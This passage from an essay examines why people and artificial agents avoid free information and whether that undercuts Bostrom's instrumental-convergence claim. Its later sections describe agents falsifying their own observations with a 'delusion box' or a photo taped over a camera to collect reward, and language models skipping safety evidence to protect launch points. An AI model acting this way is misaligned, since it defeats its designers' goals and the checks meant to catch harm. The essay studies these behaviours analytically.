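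Results from the group with a fixed rate of 55 cents cast doubt on the self-control explanation. In models like Carrillo and Mariotti's, a person who does not know her rate has accurate beliefs and works for the average rate, which here was 55 cents, so she should do about as much as someone who is certain of 55 cents. But people who did not know their rate completed 28.8 strings on average across both groups, compared with 24.7 for people on the fixed rate (p = 0.0015).

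Huck and colleagues conclude that ignorance let people hope for the higher rate, as in the optimal expectations model that Oster and colleagues applied to Huntington's disease. People guaranteed 80 cents did about as much work as people with the uncertain rate. But the researchers did not measure what people believed, and optimism alone cannot easily explain why people who might be earning 10 cents did at least as well as people who knew they were earning €1. Huck and colleagues suggest that some people on the high rate choked under pressure, but acknowledge that the evidence is inconclusive.

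### Distasteful bets and desserts

Woolley and Risen's experiment, which Golman and colleagues describe, fits strategic ignorance better. They offered museum visitors a bet on a student's grade that would pay between $0 and $25 if they won and cost them nothing if they lost. Before deciding whether to take the bet, visitors could find out the exact amount.

When the bet paid out if the student got a B− or worse, 57.8 percent of participants chose not to know the amount, compared with 42.9 percent when it paid out for an A or better. Most people did not want to profit from a student's failure, and knowing that the sum was large would have made the bet harder to refuse. Not every decision to stay ignorant should be counted as strategic, though, because many participants did so even when the bet was on a student doing well.

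People probably avoided learning the amount to protect a decision, not just because the bet was unpleasant to think about. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), Woolley describes a comparison in which some participants could accept or refuse the bet against the student, while others had to take it. Those with a choice were more likely to avoid learning the amount, even though the bet was equally unpleasant for both groups.

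Woolley and Risen also asked people to imagine ordering a slice of chocolate cake, and 62.7 percent did not want to know how many calories it had. The researchers then showed everyone a calorie count. A high count made people less likely to order the cake, even among those who had not wanted to know. In a second study, people who expected calorie counts to put them off dessert were more likely to ask for a menu without them.

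The woman in the smoking example stays ignorant to protect her health, but people can also stay ignorant so that they can indulge. *Strategic self-ignorance* reports an experiment with real meals in which 58 percent of people ignored free information about calories, and those at risk ate significantly more as a result. The study treats their ignorance as an excuse for harming their future selves, like the excuse people had for harming a stranger in the game with hidden payments.

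Whether such ignorance is a mistake depends on which of a person's conflicting wishes should count. Woolley points out that the diners may be wrong to avoid the calorie count, or wrong to let it influence them once they see it. Someone who rarely orders dessert and knows that seeing the calories would spoil it may be wise not to look.

### Ignorance that others can see

Learning something can hurt even an agent with perfect self-control if other people know that she has learned it. The economist Thomas Schelling made this point about bargaining in the 1950s. A union leader who doesn't ask his members what offer they would accept gains an advantage only if management knows that he hasn't asked.

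Golman and colleagues describe an experiment by Poulsen and Roos (2010) that isolates this effect. Two players each demanded a share of a sum of money. If their demands together did not exceed the sum, both got what they asked for. Otherwise, both got nothing. The first player made a demand, and the second could choose whether to see it before making their own.

If the first player demands 90 percent and the second player sees this, the best she can do is ask for the remaining 10. A first player who knows that she will look can therefore safely demand that much. If he knows that she won't look, he has to guess what she will ask for, and an even split is the obvious guess. After some practice, more than 80 percent of second players publicly chose not to see the demand. When the first player could not find out whether they had looked, more than 80 percent looked. These players refused the information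 only when refusing would influence their opponent.

Good's proof does not cover this case. The second player can still ask for half after seeing the first player's demand, but she will get nothing if that demand is 90 percent.

In a similar experiment by Conrads and Irlenbusch (2013), one player proposed a division of money, and chance determined whether it was good or bad for the other player. Proposers could choose whether to find out which it was. Many stayed ignorant when the other player would be told of this choice, and the other player was then less likely to reject the offer. Very few proposers stayed ignorant when the choice was secret.

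Ignorance can also make others willing to cooperate. In an example from Golman and colleagues, a company hesitates to spend time planning a campaign with an advertising agency because the agency could later raise its fees to match the campaign's value. The agency can reassure the company by not asking for its sales forecasts until the two have agreed on a price.

Sometimes both sides of a deal lose if either learns too much. A farmer and an insurer can agree on drought insurance only while neither knows whether a drought is coming. If both saw a reliable forecast, whichever of them was going to lose money would back out. Even if only the insurer saw it, the farmer could infer from the insurer's willingness to sell that there would be no drought.

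The tactic works only if the opponent notices the ignorance and does not suspect a secret look. Golman and colleagues also note that by staying ignorant, a player can commit herself only to what would be best given her existing beliefs. For instance, if a borrower would do best to keep the money anyway, she cannot make her promise to repay more believable by refusing to learn something.

### Preferences outside expected utility

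In all these cases, the agent can still maximize expected utility. Some decision theorists think a rational agent may choose in other ways, and such an agent may not want free information even when no one else is involved and her tastes never change.

The standard argument for departing from expected utility comes from the economist Maurice Allais. *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow 2019) gives a version with four lotteries of 100 tickets each. The last column uses a rule described below.

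| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 1,000 |
| Lottery 2 | $0 | $2,000 | $1,000 | 990 |
| Lottery 3 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 | 12 |
| Lottery 4 | $0 | $2,000 | $0 | 20 |

Many people prefer Lottery 1 to Lottery 2 because Lottery 1 is safe. They also prefer Lottery 4 to Lottery 3, because neither is safe and Lottery 4 pays more. No expected utility maximizer can have both preferences. Lotteries 1 and 2 differ only on tickets 1 to 11, and they differ there in the same way as Lotteries 3 and 4. What the other tickets pay should therefore make no difference, a requirement called the independence condition.

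The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a rule that allows these preferences. It starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of getting at least that much. In Campbell-Moore and Salow's example, the function squares the probability, which gives more influence to the worst cases. Lottery 2 pays at least $0, so the calculation starts at 0. The chance of getting at least $1,000 is 0.99, which squares to about 0.98 and adds 980. The chance of getting a further $1,000 is 0.1, which squares to 0.01 and adds 10, for a total of about 990.

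Suppose a woman who follows this rule is choosing between Lotteries 1 and 2, and someone offers to tell her whether her ticket is one of the first 11. If it isn't, both lotteries pay $1,000. If it is, Lottery 2 has a 10 in 11 chance of paying $2,000, which is worth about 1,653 to her under the rule, so she will choose it. Accepting the information therefore gives her the same prizes with the same probabilities as choosing Lottery 2 at the start, which is worth only 990 to her. If she refuses, she can take Lottery 1, which is worth 1,000 to her, so she would pay up to about $9.90 not to be told.

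Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, proved that anyone who violates independence will sometimes refuse free information, given a few standard conditions such as being able to rank all the options. The violation always involves a pair of options that the person ranks one way before learning some fact and the other way afterward. If she foresees this, she will prefer not to learn the fact. Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"*, adds that she need not avoid information in every situation. For example, if separate throws of a die settled the two options, she might welcome the results.

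Buchak's explanation, in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), is that evidence can be misleading. The woman might learn that her ticket is one of the first 11, switch to Lottery 2 and then find that she has ticket 1, which pays nothing. The possible gains always make up for this risk for an expected utility maximizer, but they may not for someone who gives extra weight to the worst cases.

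The woman would not have to refuse the information if she could make a plan and keep to it. She could look, learn that her ticket was among the first 11 and take Lottery 1 anyway. Campbell-Moore and Salow note that theories on which rational people keep to their plans can preserve the rule that one should always accept free evidence, although somewhat trivially. Without such resolve, she resembles the woman who avoids learning the risks of smoking, since both expect to do something later that they disapprove of now. But the first woman's later choice would result from new information, while her basic attitudes to money and risk stayed the same.

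### Imprecise probabilities and unreliable updating

Good's proof also assumes that the agent gives each hypothesis a single probability. Some philosophers and statisticians think a single number is too precise when there is little evidence, and represent uncertainty with a set of probabilities instead. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld showed in 2008 that an agent with such beliefs may in effect give something up to avoid free evidence.

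The usual reason is dilation, in which new information makes a person's beliefs less precise. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, then draws a ball from an urn in which between 10 and 90 percent of the balls are red. A man can bet on the coin, winning $3 on heads and losing $2 on tails. The chance of heads is 50 percent, so the bet is worth 50 cents on average.

Before he decides, he can hear whether the coin and the ball "match", meaning heads with a red ball or tails with another color. If they match, the coin shows heads exactly when the ball is red, so his probability for heads becomes the unknown share of red balls. If they do not match, it becomes the unknown share of other balls. Either share could be anywhere from 10 to 90 percent, so both answers replace his exact 50 percent probability for heads with that whole range.

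Suppose he judges each option by the least favorable probability in his set. After either announcement, he will assume heads has a 10 percent chance, value the bet at −$1.50, and decline it. Since he can foresee this, he would pay up to 50 cents not to hear the announcement. *When Ignorance Is Bliss* argues that people with sets of probabilities are better off ignoring information in some situations, even when it is relevant to what they want to predict.

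Another assumption is that the agent is certain it will update correctly. Neth shows in *Rational Aversion to Information* that an expected utility maximizer who is unsure of this can be rationally required to refuse free and relevant information. People have reason to be unsure. Golman and colleagues describe the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know something overestimate how much others know. A seller who knows about a defect may overestimate how many buyers will notice it. In one experiment, people paid for information that distorted their judgments in this way and lost money as a result. They should have refused it, but apparently did not foresee the effect.

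### Whether the fault lies in the decision rule

One reply to these formal results is that a rule for choosing must be defective if following it means refusing free information. Wakker held this view, and meant his proof as an argument for independence, and so for expected utility. If a person has some other reason to refuse, such as fear of the news, Wakker would include that in the description of the outcomes and leave the theory unchanged.

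Wakker acknowledged that this can look circular, because a defender of independence can always claim that the information changed something else that mattered. The economist David Kelsey, in a comment published with Sobel's, gave the example of a man who declines a test for a gene that would kill him at around 40. The man doesn't want to live with the knowledge, even if it would not affect what he can do. Wakker replied that a person should be indifferent to a test that affects neither his actions nor his utilities, but that this test does seem to affect the man's utilities. Kelsey also thought that welcoming information should follow from more basic principles of rational choice, and not be one of them.

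Similar disagreements exist about sets of probabilities. Some critics see dilation as a reason to reject such sets, while Seidenfeld would reject the worst-case rule instead. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, prefer theories that permit people to refuse free evidence over theories that require them to refuse it. For example, a rule could allow any option that is best according to at least one probability in the set. The man with the coin could then take the bet after either announcement, so he would not need to avoid hearing the announcement.

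The reply is fairly strong against the worst-case rule, because the man pays to avoid an announcement even though he knows exactly how the coin and the urn work. It is weaker against Buchak's rule, because many people still find the Allais preferences reasonable after thinking about them. Campbell-Moore and Salow do not say whether one should give up those preferences or accept that avoiding evidence can be rational. They do argue against Buchak's suggested compromise, that avoiding evidence may serve a person's goals but is still a failure to pursue the truth. They argue that if the same caution about risk applies to the accuracy of one's beliefs, avoiding evidence can sometimes be the better choice for accuracy too.

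The reply does not work against strategic ignorance in bargaining. The second player in Poulsen and Roos's experiment does better by not looking at her opponent's demand, because he asks for less when he knows that she can't see it. This is true even if she has consistent preferences, exact probabilities and perfect self-control, and maximizes expected utility throughout.

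## Whether information avoidance refutes the claim about knowledge-seeking

Whether people's refusal of information counts against the claim that intelligent agents seek knowledge depends on which version of the claim is meant. The strongest version is that every intelligent agent seeks all the knowledge it can get. A weaker one is that most agents, whatever their final goals, seek knowledge that is useful to those goals. A third, narrower version is that agents with large, open-ended goals seek a great deal of knowledge.

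The people who gave up $10 to avoid learning a herpes test result are counterexamples to the strongest version of the claim, provided they count as intelligent agents. That version was never plausible, because an agent has no instrumental reason to learn facts that will never affect what it does. Bostrom did not hold it, and he lists scientific curiosity among the human values that a superintelligence might lack.

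He did assert the other two claims. The modest one allows exceptions, so refuting it would take evidence that most agents refuse useful knowledge. In most of the experiments, including those on herpes tests and hidden payments, only a minority of people clearly refused such knowledge.

Huntington's disease is a harder case for the claim, because most people at risk decline a useful test. But these people are all human, and Bostrom describes human minds as a small cluster in the space of possible minds. Even a refusal common to all humans would therefore be little evidence about most possible agents. By the same reasoning, the many people who do seek useful information are only weak evidence for the claim.

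The human cases are barely relevant to agents with open-ended goals, because the people in them mostly wanted limited things, such as a comfortable retirement or peace of mind. An agent may not even need an open-ended goal to seek information without limit. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep checking them to become more certain that it had succeeded. Each check would add a little less certainty, but the machine would never stop if it had nothing better to do.

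### Goals about one's own beliefs

One defense of the modest claim is that people who avoid information have final goals about their own beliefs. Someone who wants to feel hopeful, or to think of herself as fair, loses something she values for its own sake when she learns an unwelcome fact. Bostrom's exceptions cover such goals, so this kind of avoidance is consistent with the claim.

This defense could excuse any behavior, whether an investor checks his account to manage his money or avoids checking it for peace of mind. The claim would then mean only that agents seek knowledge unless they prefer not to.

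However, if we explain a refusal to look by a specific goal, we can also use that goal to predict other behavior. If people stay ignorant to protect their self-image, they should look once ignorance can no longer protect it. In Grossman and van der Weele's experiment, people did look more once they had committed to a choice. If investors avoid checking their accounts because it is unpleasant, people without stocks should not mind checking when the stock market falls. Among the Vanguard customers who had never held stocks and showed a clear response, two-thirds looked more when the market fell.

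Other predictions have done less well, such as Kőszegi's prediction that people will be less willing to seek a diagnosis for a more serious disease. These results show that evidence can count against the defense, but a defender can still invent a new goal after each failure. The defense is therefore convincing only where researchers have specified the goal in advance and tested it. The survey about unread Stasi files does not meet this standard, because it recorded people's reasons without testing them.

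The defense also weakens the claim. If many agents care about their own beliefs, predicting whether an agent will seek useful information requires first knowing what it wants. Much of the appeal of Bostrom's thesis was that it seemed to allow such predictions without that knowledge.

### Whether more capable agents would outgrow avoidance

Another defense is that people avoid information by mistake, and that more capable agents would not. People do make this kind of mistake, for example when they expect bad news to hurt for longer than it does. An agent that predicted its own reactions accurately would have fewer reasons to avoid information.

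Oster and colleagues argue that declining the test for Huntington's disease can be optimal, because a person can value years of hope more than being able to plan better. It is not obvious that greater intelligence would lead that person to take the test.

Yet their model also partly supports the view that avoidance is an error. In the model, staying ignorant is better only for someone who can hold a false belief about her risk, so greater intelligence would remove this reason for ignorance if it made beliefs more accurate. But an agent that understood its own mind well might also be better at controlling what it believed.

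Dread, by contrast, can lead someone to avoid information without making any mistake that a more capable agent would correct, as when the woman in the earlier example of squared distress declines the test. Whether capable agents would stop avoiding information therefore depends partly on how much avoidance comes from false hope and how much from dread, which the experiments have not separated. Untested people with few symptoms in the PHAROS study were only slightly too optimistic about their risk, so false hope is probably not the whole explanation. Capable agents would also still refuse information for strategic reasons, as in bargaining.

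### Predicting behavior without knowing the goals

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats information as a form of power. In his sense, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. He represents ignorance about what an agent wants by drawing its utilities at random, without favoring any outcome, and excludes only agents that are indifferent between all outcomes.

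Suppose a machine can press one of two buttons. One makes paperclips and the other makes thumbtacks, and a coin toss has decided which is which. If the machine presses a button without seeing the coin, it has an even chance of making each product. If it looks first, it can choose paperclips, choose thumbtacks, or still press at random. Looking adds options without removing any, so a machine that prefers one product will look, and one that is indifferent has no reason to refuse.

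Tarsney proves that when one option offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first option widens the range of possibilities in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. He notes that his argument about information is closely related to Good's theorem.

But most real choices remove some options, so the result may not apply to them. Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what agents with unknown goals are likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A "veto" lets an agent rule out one of them and leave the other three equally likely. A "boost" lets it raise one outcome's chance to a half and leave the others at one-sixth each.

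| What the agent wants | Chance of success with the veto | Chance of success with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Anything except one disaster | 100% | 83% |
| Only one of the four outcomes | 33% | 50% |

We cannot say which ability or which information most agents would choose unless we know which sort of agent is more common. For example, a warning about the one dangerous road and a tip about the one good road are useful to different travelers.

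An agent's goals matter less if it has a chance of nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney expects most agents to find such power tempting, unless they can already expect something very good without it or pursuing it would require great sacrifices. In a world of many competing agents, instrumental convergence may predict relatively little. His argument therefore supports Bostrom's claim about agents in a position to shape the future more strongly than the claim about agents in general.

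The argument about information also assumes that an agent does not care whether it has looked. An agent that values not knowing loses an option by looking. Tarsney acknowledges that agents may have preferences about their own actions, such as an aversion to seeking power. But he suggests that an agent we know nothing about is no more likely to be averse to power than attracted to it, so agents might still seek power more often than not. By the same reasoning, such an agent would be no more likely to dislike knowing than to be curious.

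In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers an agent with random desires about everything, including what it does and knows along the way. In any single decision, the agent is as likely to prefer one act to another as the reverse. Over a series of decisions, it is more likely to make some choices than others, especially those that leave more choices for later. But Gallow finds no general bias toward cognitive enhancement, which may even leave more to chance because an agent cannot foresee what it will choose once it is more intelligent. Gallow also points out that an agent might prefer not to know what the future brings.

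Whether an agent could have a reason to refuse free information depends on what it can care about. Suppose an agent has two possible acts, a fair coin determines their effects, and the agent can look at the coin before choosing without giving anything up. Its utility for each of the four combinations of act and coin result is independent and random. If it cares only about these combinations, looking helps it half the time and makes no difference otherwise, so it never has a reason to refuse.

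Suppose the agent also cares whether it looked, so that each combination has one random utility if it looked and another if it didn't. If the utilities follow a normal distribution, the agent prefers to look only about 58 percent of the time. In the other 42 percent, it would give up something to stay ignorant.

A bias toward looking remains, but it is weak. The calculation probably exaggerates how much most agents would care about having looked, because it gives this as much weight as everything else. Research on information avoidance helps show how much humans care. In Malawi, a small payment was enough to get most people to come and hear their HIV results.

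### Paying for ignorance with paperclips

An agent can refuse information even if it wants nothing but paperclips. In a case that Gallow calls "Pay for Ignorance", a perfect predictor has studied an agent's program and awarded the agent 100 paperclips if it predicted that the agent would hand over one paperclip at the end. Before then, the agent can give up 90 paperclips to stop the predictor from revealing the prediction.

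Once the agent knows the prediction, it gains nothing by handing over a paperclip, so it will keep the paperclip. The predictor will have foreseen this and awarded nothing. If the agent does not know the prediction, its choice depends on its decision theory. Evidential decision theory recommends the act one would be happiest to learn one had chosen. An agent that follows it hands over the paperclip, because doing so is a sign that it has the other 100. If the agent foresees this, it gives up 90 paperclips to stay ignorant and ends up with 9 instead of none.

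It could do better by committing itself to hand over the single paperclip even after hearing the prediction, which would leave it with 99. Good's proof does not apply to the agent that cannot commit itself, because what the agent would do with the information affects how many paperclips it already has.

### How much knowledge is useful

Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that if helping with a goal means making success more likely, an action helps only in comparison with some other action. Getting vast resources would help with almost any goal compared with getting none, but often not compared with getting moderate resources. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner store is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

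Sharadin's argument is about resources, but it also applies to information. Someone buying gum needs to know where the store is and whether it is open, but a degree in chemistry would not help. Most agents therefore have reason to seek some knowledge, but it does not follow that they have reason to seek as much as possible.

Bostrom's paperclip machine keeps checking whether it has succeeded, since each check makes it slightly more certain. It does so only because it has no better use for its resources, so it is not a counterexample. Gallow distinguishes what is worth having from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help with many goals, but most people have better things to do than try to become one. Good's theorem concerns whether free information is worth having, and an agent that has to search for information also has to consider the time and resources the search will take.

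### An agent that avoids disappointment

People usually give artificial agents their goals. In *Subjective functions* (December 2025), Gershman asks how an agent could choose its own goals. He proposes that it should pursue goals likely to turn out better than it expects.

The proposal uses ideas from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to obtain rewards. The value of pursuing a goal, V, is the total reward the agent can expect from it, with later rewards counting for less. The agent has only an estimate of this value, written V̂. Whenever things go better or worse than the estimate implied, the agent registers a prediction error. If the estimate stays fixed, the errors that the agent can expect over time add up to:

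U = V − V̂

An agent that maximizes U is attracted to pleasant surprises. If a goal is worth 0.7 and the agent's estimate is 0.5, U is 0.2 and the goal is attractive. Once the agent learns the true value, U falls to zero and the agent looks for something new. If the estimate is instead 0.9, U is −0.2, and learning the truth would disappoint the agent.

Gershman concludes that agents tend to avoid information when their estimates are too high and seek it when their estimates are too low. The agent gives less weight to later errors, so it has reason to put off a disappointment. If each step of delay reduces the weight by 10 percent, a disappointment of 0.2 counts as about 0.12 after five steps.

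Gershman suggests that this could explain why people avoided further results about their intelligence or looks after unfavorable early ones, and why people at risk of Huntington's disease both underestimate their risk and avoid the test. For the opposite case, he cites a 1974 experiment in which pigeons could choose a certain reward or one that came only half the time. They preferred the uncertain reward when colored lights announced whether it was coming, but not when the lights were uninformative. He attributes this to the pigeons' estimates being too low.

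These are interpretations of earlier findings, and Gershman leaves new experiments with people and simulated agents to later work. It is also unclear how an agent could act on a disappointment it does not foresee. If the agent knew its estimate was too high, it could lower the estimate. The formula avoids this problem by assuming that the estimate stays fixed or changes slowly. The optimal expectations model has a similar problem.

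Gershman's model does not require the agent to have feelings. An agent could avoid information just because its goals depend on its own estimates. Gershman also wanted goals that an agent could not easily satisfy by fooling itself. If the agent came to regard everything as rewarding, it would have no pleasant surprises to expect, and U would fall to zero.

### Agents that falsify their own observations

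Some simpler agents would have good reason to fool themselves. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagined giving an idealized agent a "delusion box", a device that lets it control its own observations. They compared four such agents, each with a different aim: reward, a set goal, accurate predictions or knowledge.

They argued that all the agents except the knowledge-seeking one would choose to use the box. A reward-seeking agent's utility depends only on what it observes, as LessWrong's *delusion box* explains. It would therefore replace its observations with whatever signals the maximum reward, regardless of what happened outside. Similarly, a goal-seeking agent could show itself that it had reached its goal, and a prediction-seeking agent could feed itself observations that were easy to predict.

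A knowledge-seeking agent has much less use for the box, because observations it has made up tell it little about the world. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) defines this agent as one whose only aim is to explore its world as well as possible, without a teacher to reward it, so knowledge is its final goal. An agent that wants knowledge only as a means to seeing a certain signal has no such protection against the box.

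The reward-seeking agent resembles the chooser who wanted to feel fair in the game with hidden payments, because each can get what it wants by controlling what it sees. Unlike someone who dreads bad news, the agent doesn't object to knowing that its observations are false. It still needs some knowledge, such as how to use the box and keep it running. When Ring and Orseau also let the environment alter the agent's program, the reward seeker behaved like an agent whose only task was to survive. Such an agent fits the modest claim about useful knowledge, but little of the knowledge useful to it concerns what its designers wanted it to do.

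Hibbard (2011, *Model-based Utility Functions*) points out that Ring and Orseau's formal arguments are not complete proofs. He also wanted a remedy that works for many kinds of agent, not just those designed to seek knowledge. He proposes calculating an agent's utility from its model of the world instead of directly from its observations.

Suppose designers want a robot to keep a room clean. If its utility depends on what its camera shows, the robot can tape a photograph of a clean room over the lens. If its utility depends on its model of the room, it can predict that the room behind the photograph will still be dirty, so it gains nothing from the trick. It also has a reason to keep its observations accurate, because it needs them to improve the model.

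Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that such a design can avoid self-delusion. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he concedes that the design depends on an accurate model, but replies that an agent with an inaccurate model will have more basic problems, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry his hair with it.

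### Experiments with language models

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tested whether four language models, all since superseded, would avoid information. In each of 900 scenarios, a model had to decide whether to inspect safety evidence before launching a system in a field such as healthcare or fraud detection. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150, and canceling earned nothing. The scenarios varied how likely a problem was, how serious it would be and how much the inspection cost.

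When the prompt offered a named report, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it in 96 percent of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72 percent, GPT-5.5 in 68 percent and o3 in 48 percent. To find out why models skipped the evidence, Tafveez changed the conditions in 50 of the scenarios.

| Condition | GPT-5.5 | o3 | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Free, but may delay or cancel the launch | 100% | 40% | 100% | 90% |
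| Costs 60 points | 33% | 18% | 72% | 32% |

All four models always inspected the evidence when doing so lost them no points and had no other consequences. Skipping it to save 60 points is not information avoidance by Golman and colleagues' definition. o3 came closest to avoidance when inspecting lost it no points but brought a duty to fix any problem and might delay or cancel the launch. When Tafveez kept the duty but removed the threat of cancellation, o3 inspected 86 percent of the time, so it seems to have been protecting its points more than avoiding knowledge. The 50 scenarios included some in which models had been reluctant to inspect, so the percentages do not show how models behave in general.

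The models nearly always explained their choices by comparing costs and benefits, but they did not weigh them very consistently. If an undiscovered problem always made the launch fail, an inspection would be worth 150 points times the probability of a problem, or 15 points at 10 percent and 105 points at 70 percent. An agent that reasoned this way would spend 60 points on an inspection at 70 percent but not at 10 percent. Yet raising the probability from 10 to 70 percent increased inspections by at most 21 percentage points. The seriousness of the problem mattered much more. For example, o3 inspected 15 percent of the time when the likely problem was negligible and 89 percent of the time when it was severe.

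No model's explanation for skipping the evidence was coded as strategic ignorance. Tafveez warns that this is weak evidence, because the coding rules favored cost-benefit explanations and models can leave out what influenced them. A test of behavior is more informative. When Tafveez removed the cost of inspection in cases where models had skipped the evidence, the models inspected it 91 to 100 percent of the time.

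Language-model agents also miss useful information without avoiding it. In *SEAM* (2026), the fact that made a task harmful was in an extra email, outside the steps of the task. Agents operating a computer opened that email in none of the runs in one setting and 6 percent in another. They stopped the task in eight of the nine runs in which they opened it. *BlindToChange* (2026) reports that leading agents almost always find a recent change in the world when asked about it, but often miss it when a request depends on the change without mentioning it.

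*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted solutions where agents would come across them. Agents often failed to use these solutions. The researchers looked for signs that the agents had suspected a trap and found none. In more than 96 percent of the cases the researchers analyzed from one set of programming tasks, the agents' reasoning did not acknowledge the planted solution.

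These agents did not recognize that the information was useful, whereas many people who decline a medical test know that the result would be useful. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to recognize more of the means that would serve their goals. If he is right, failures to recognize useful information should become rarer as agents improve, even if refusals that come from an agent's goals do not. In the experiments with planted solutions, agents did use the solutions more often when they had a larger reasoning budget.
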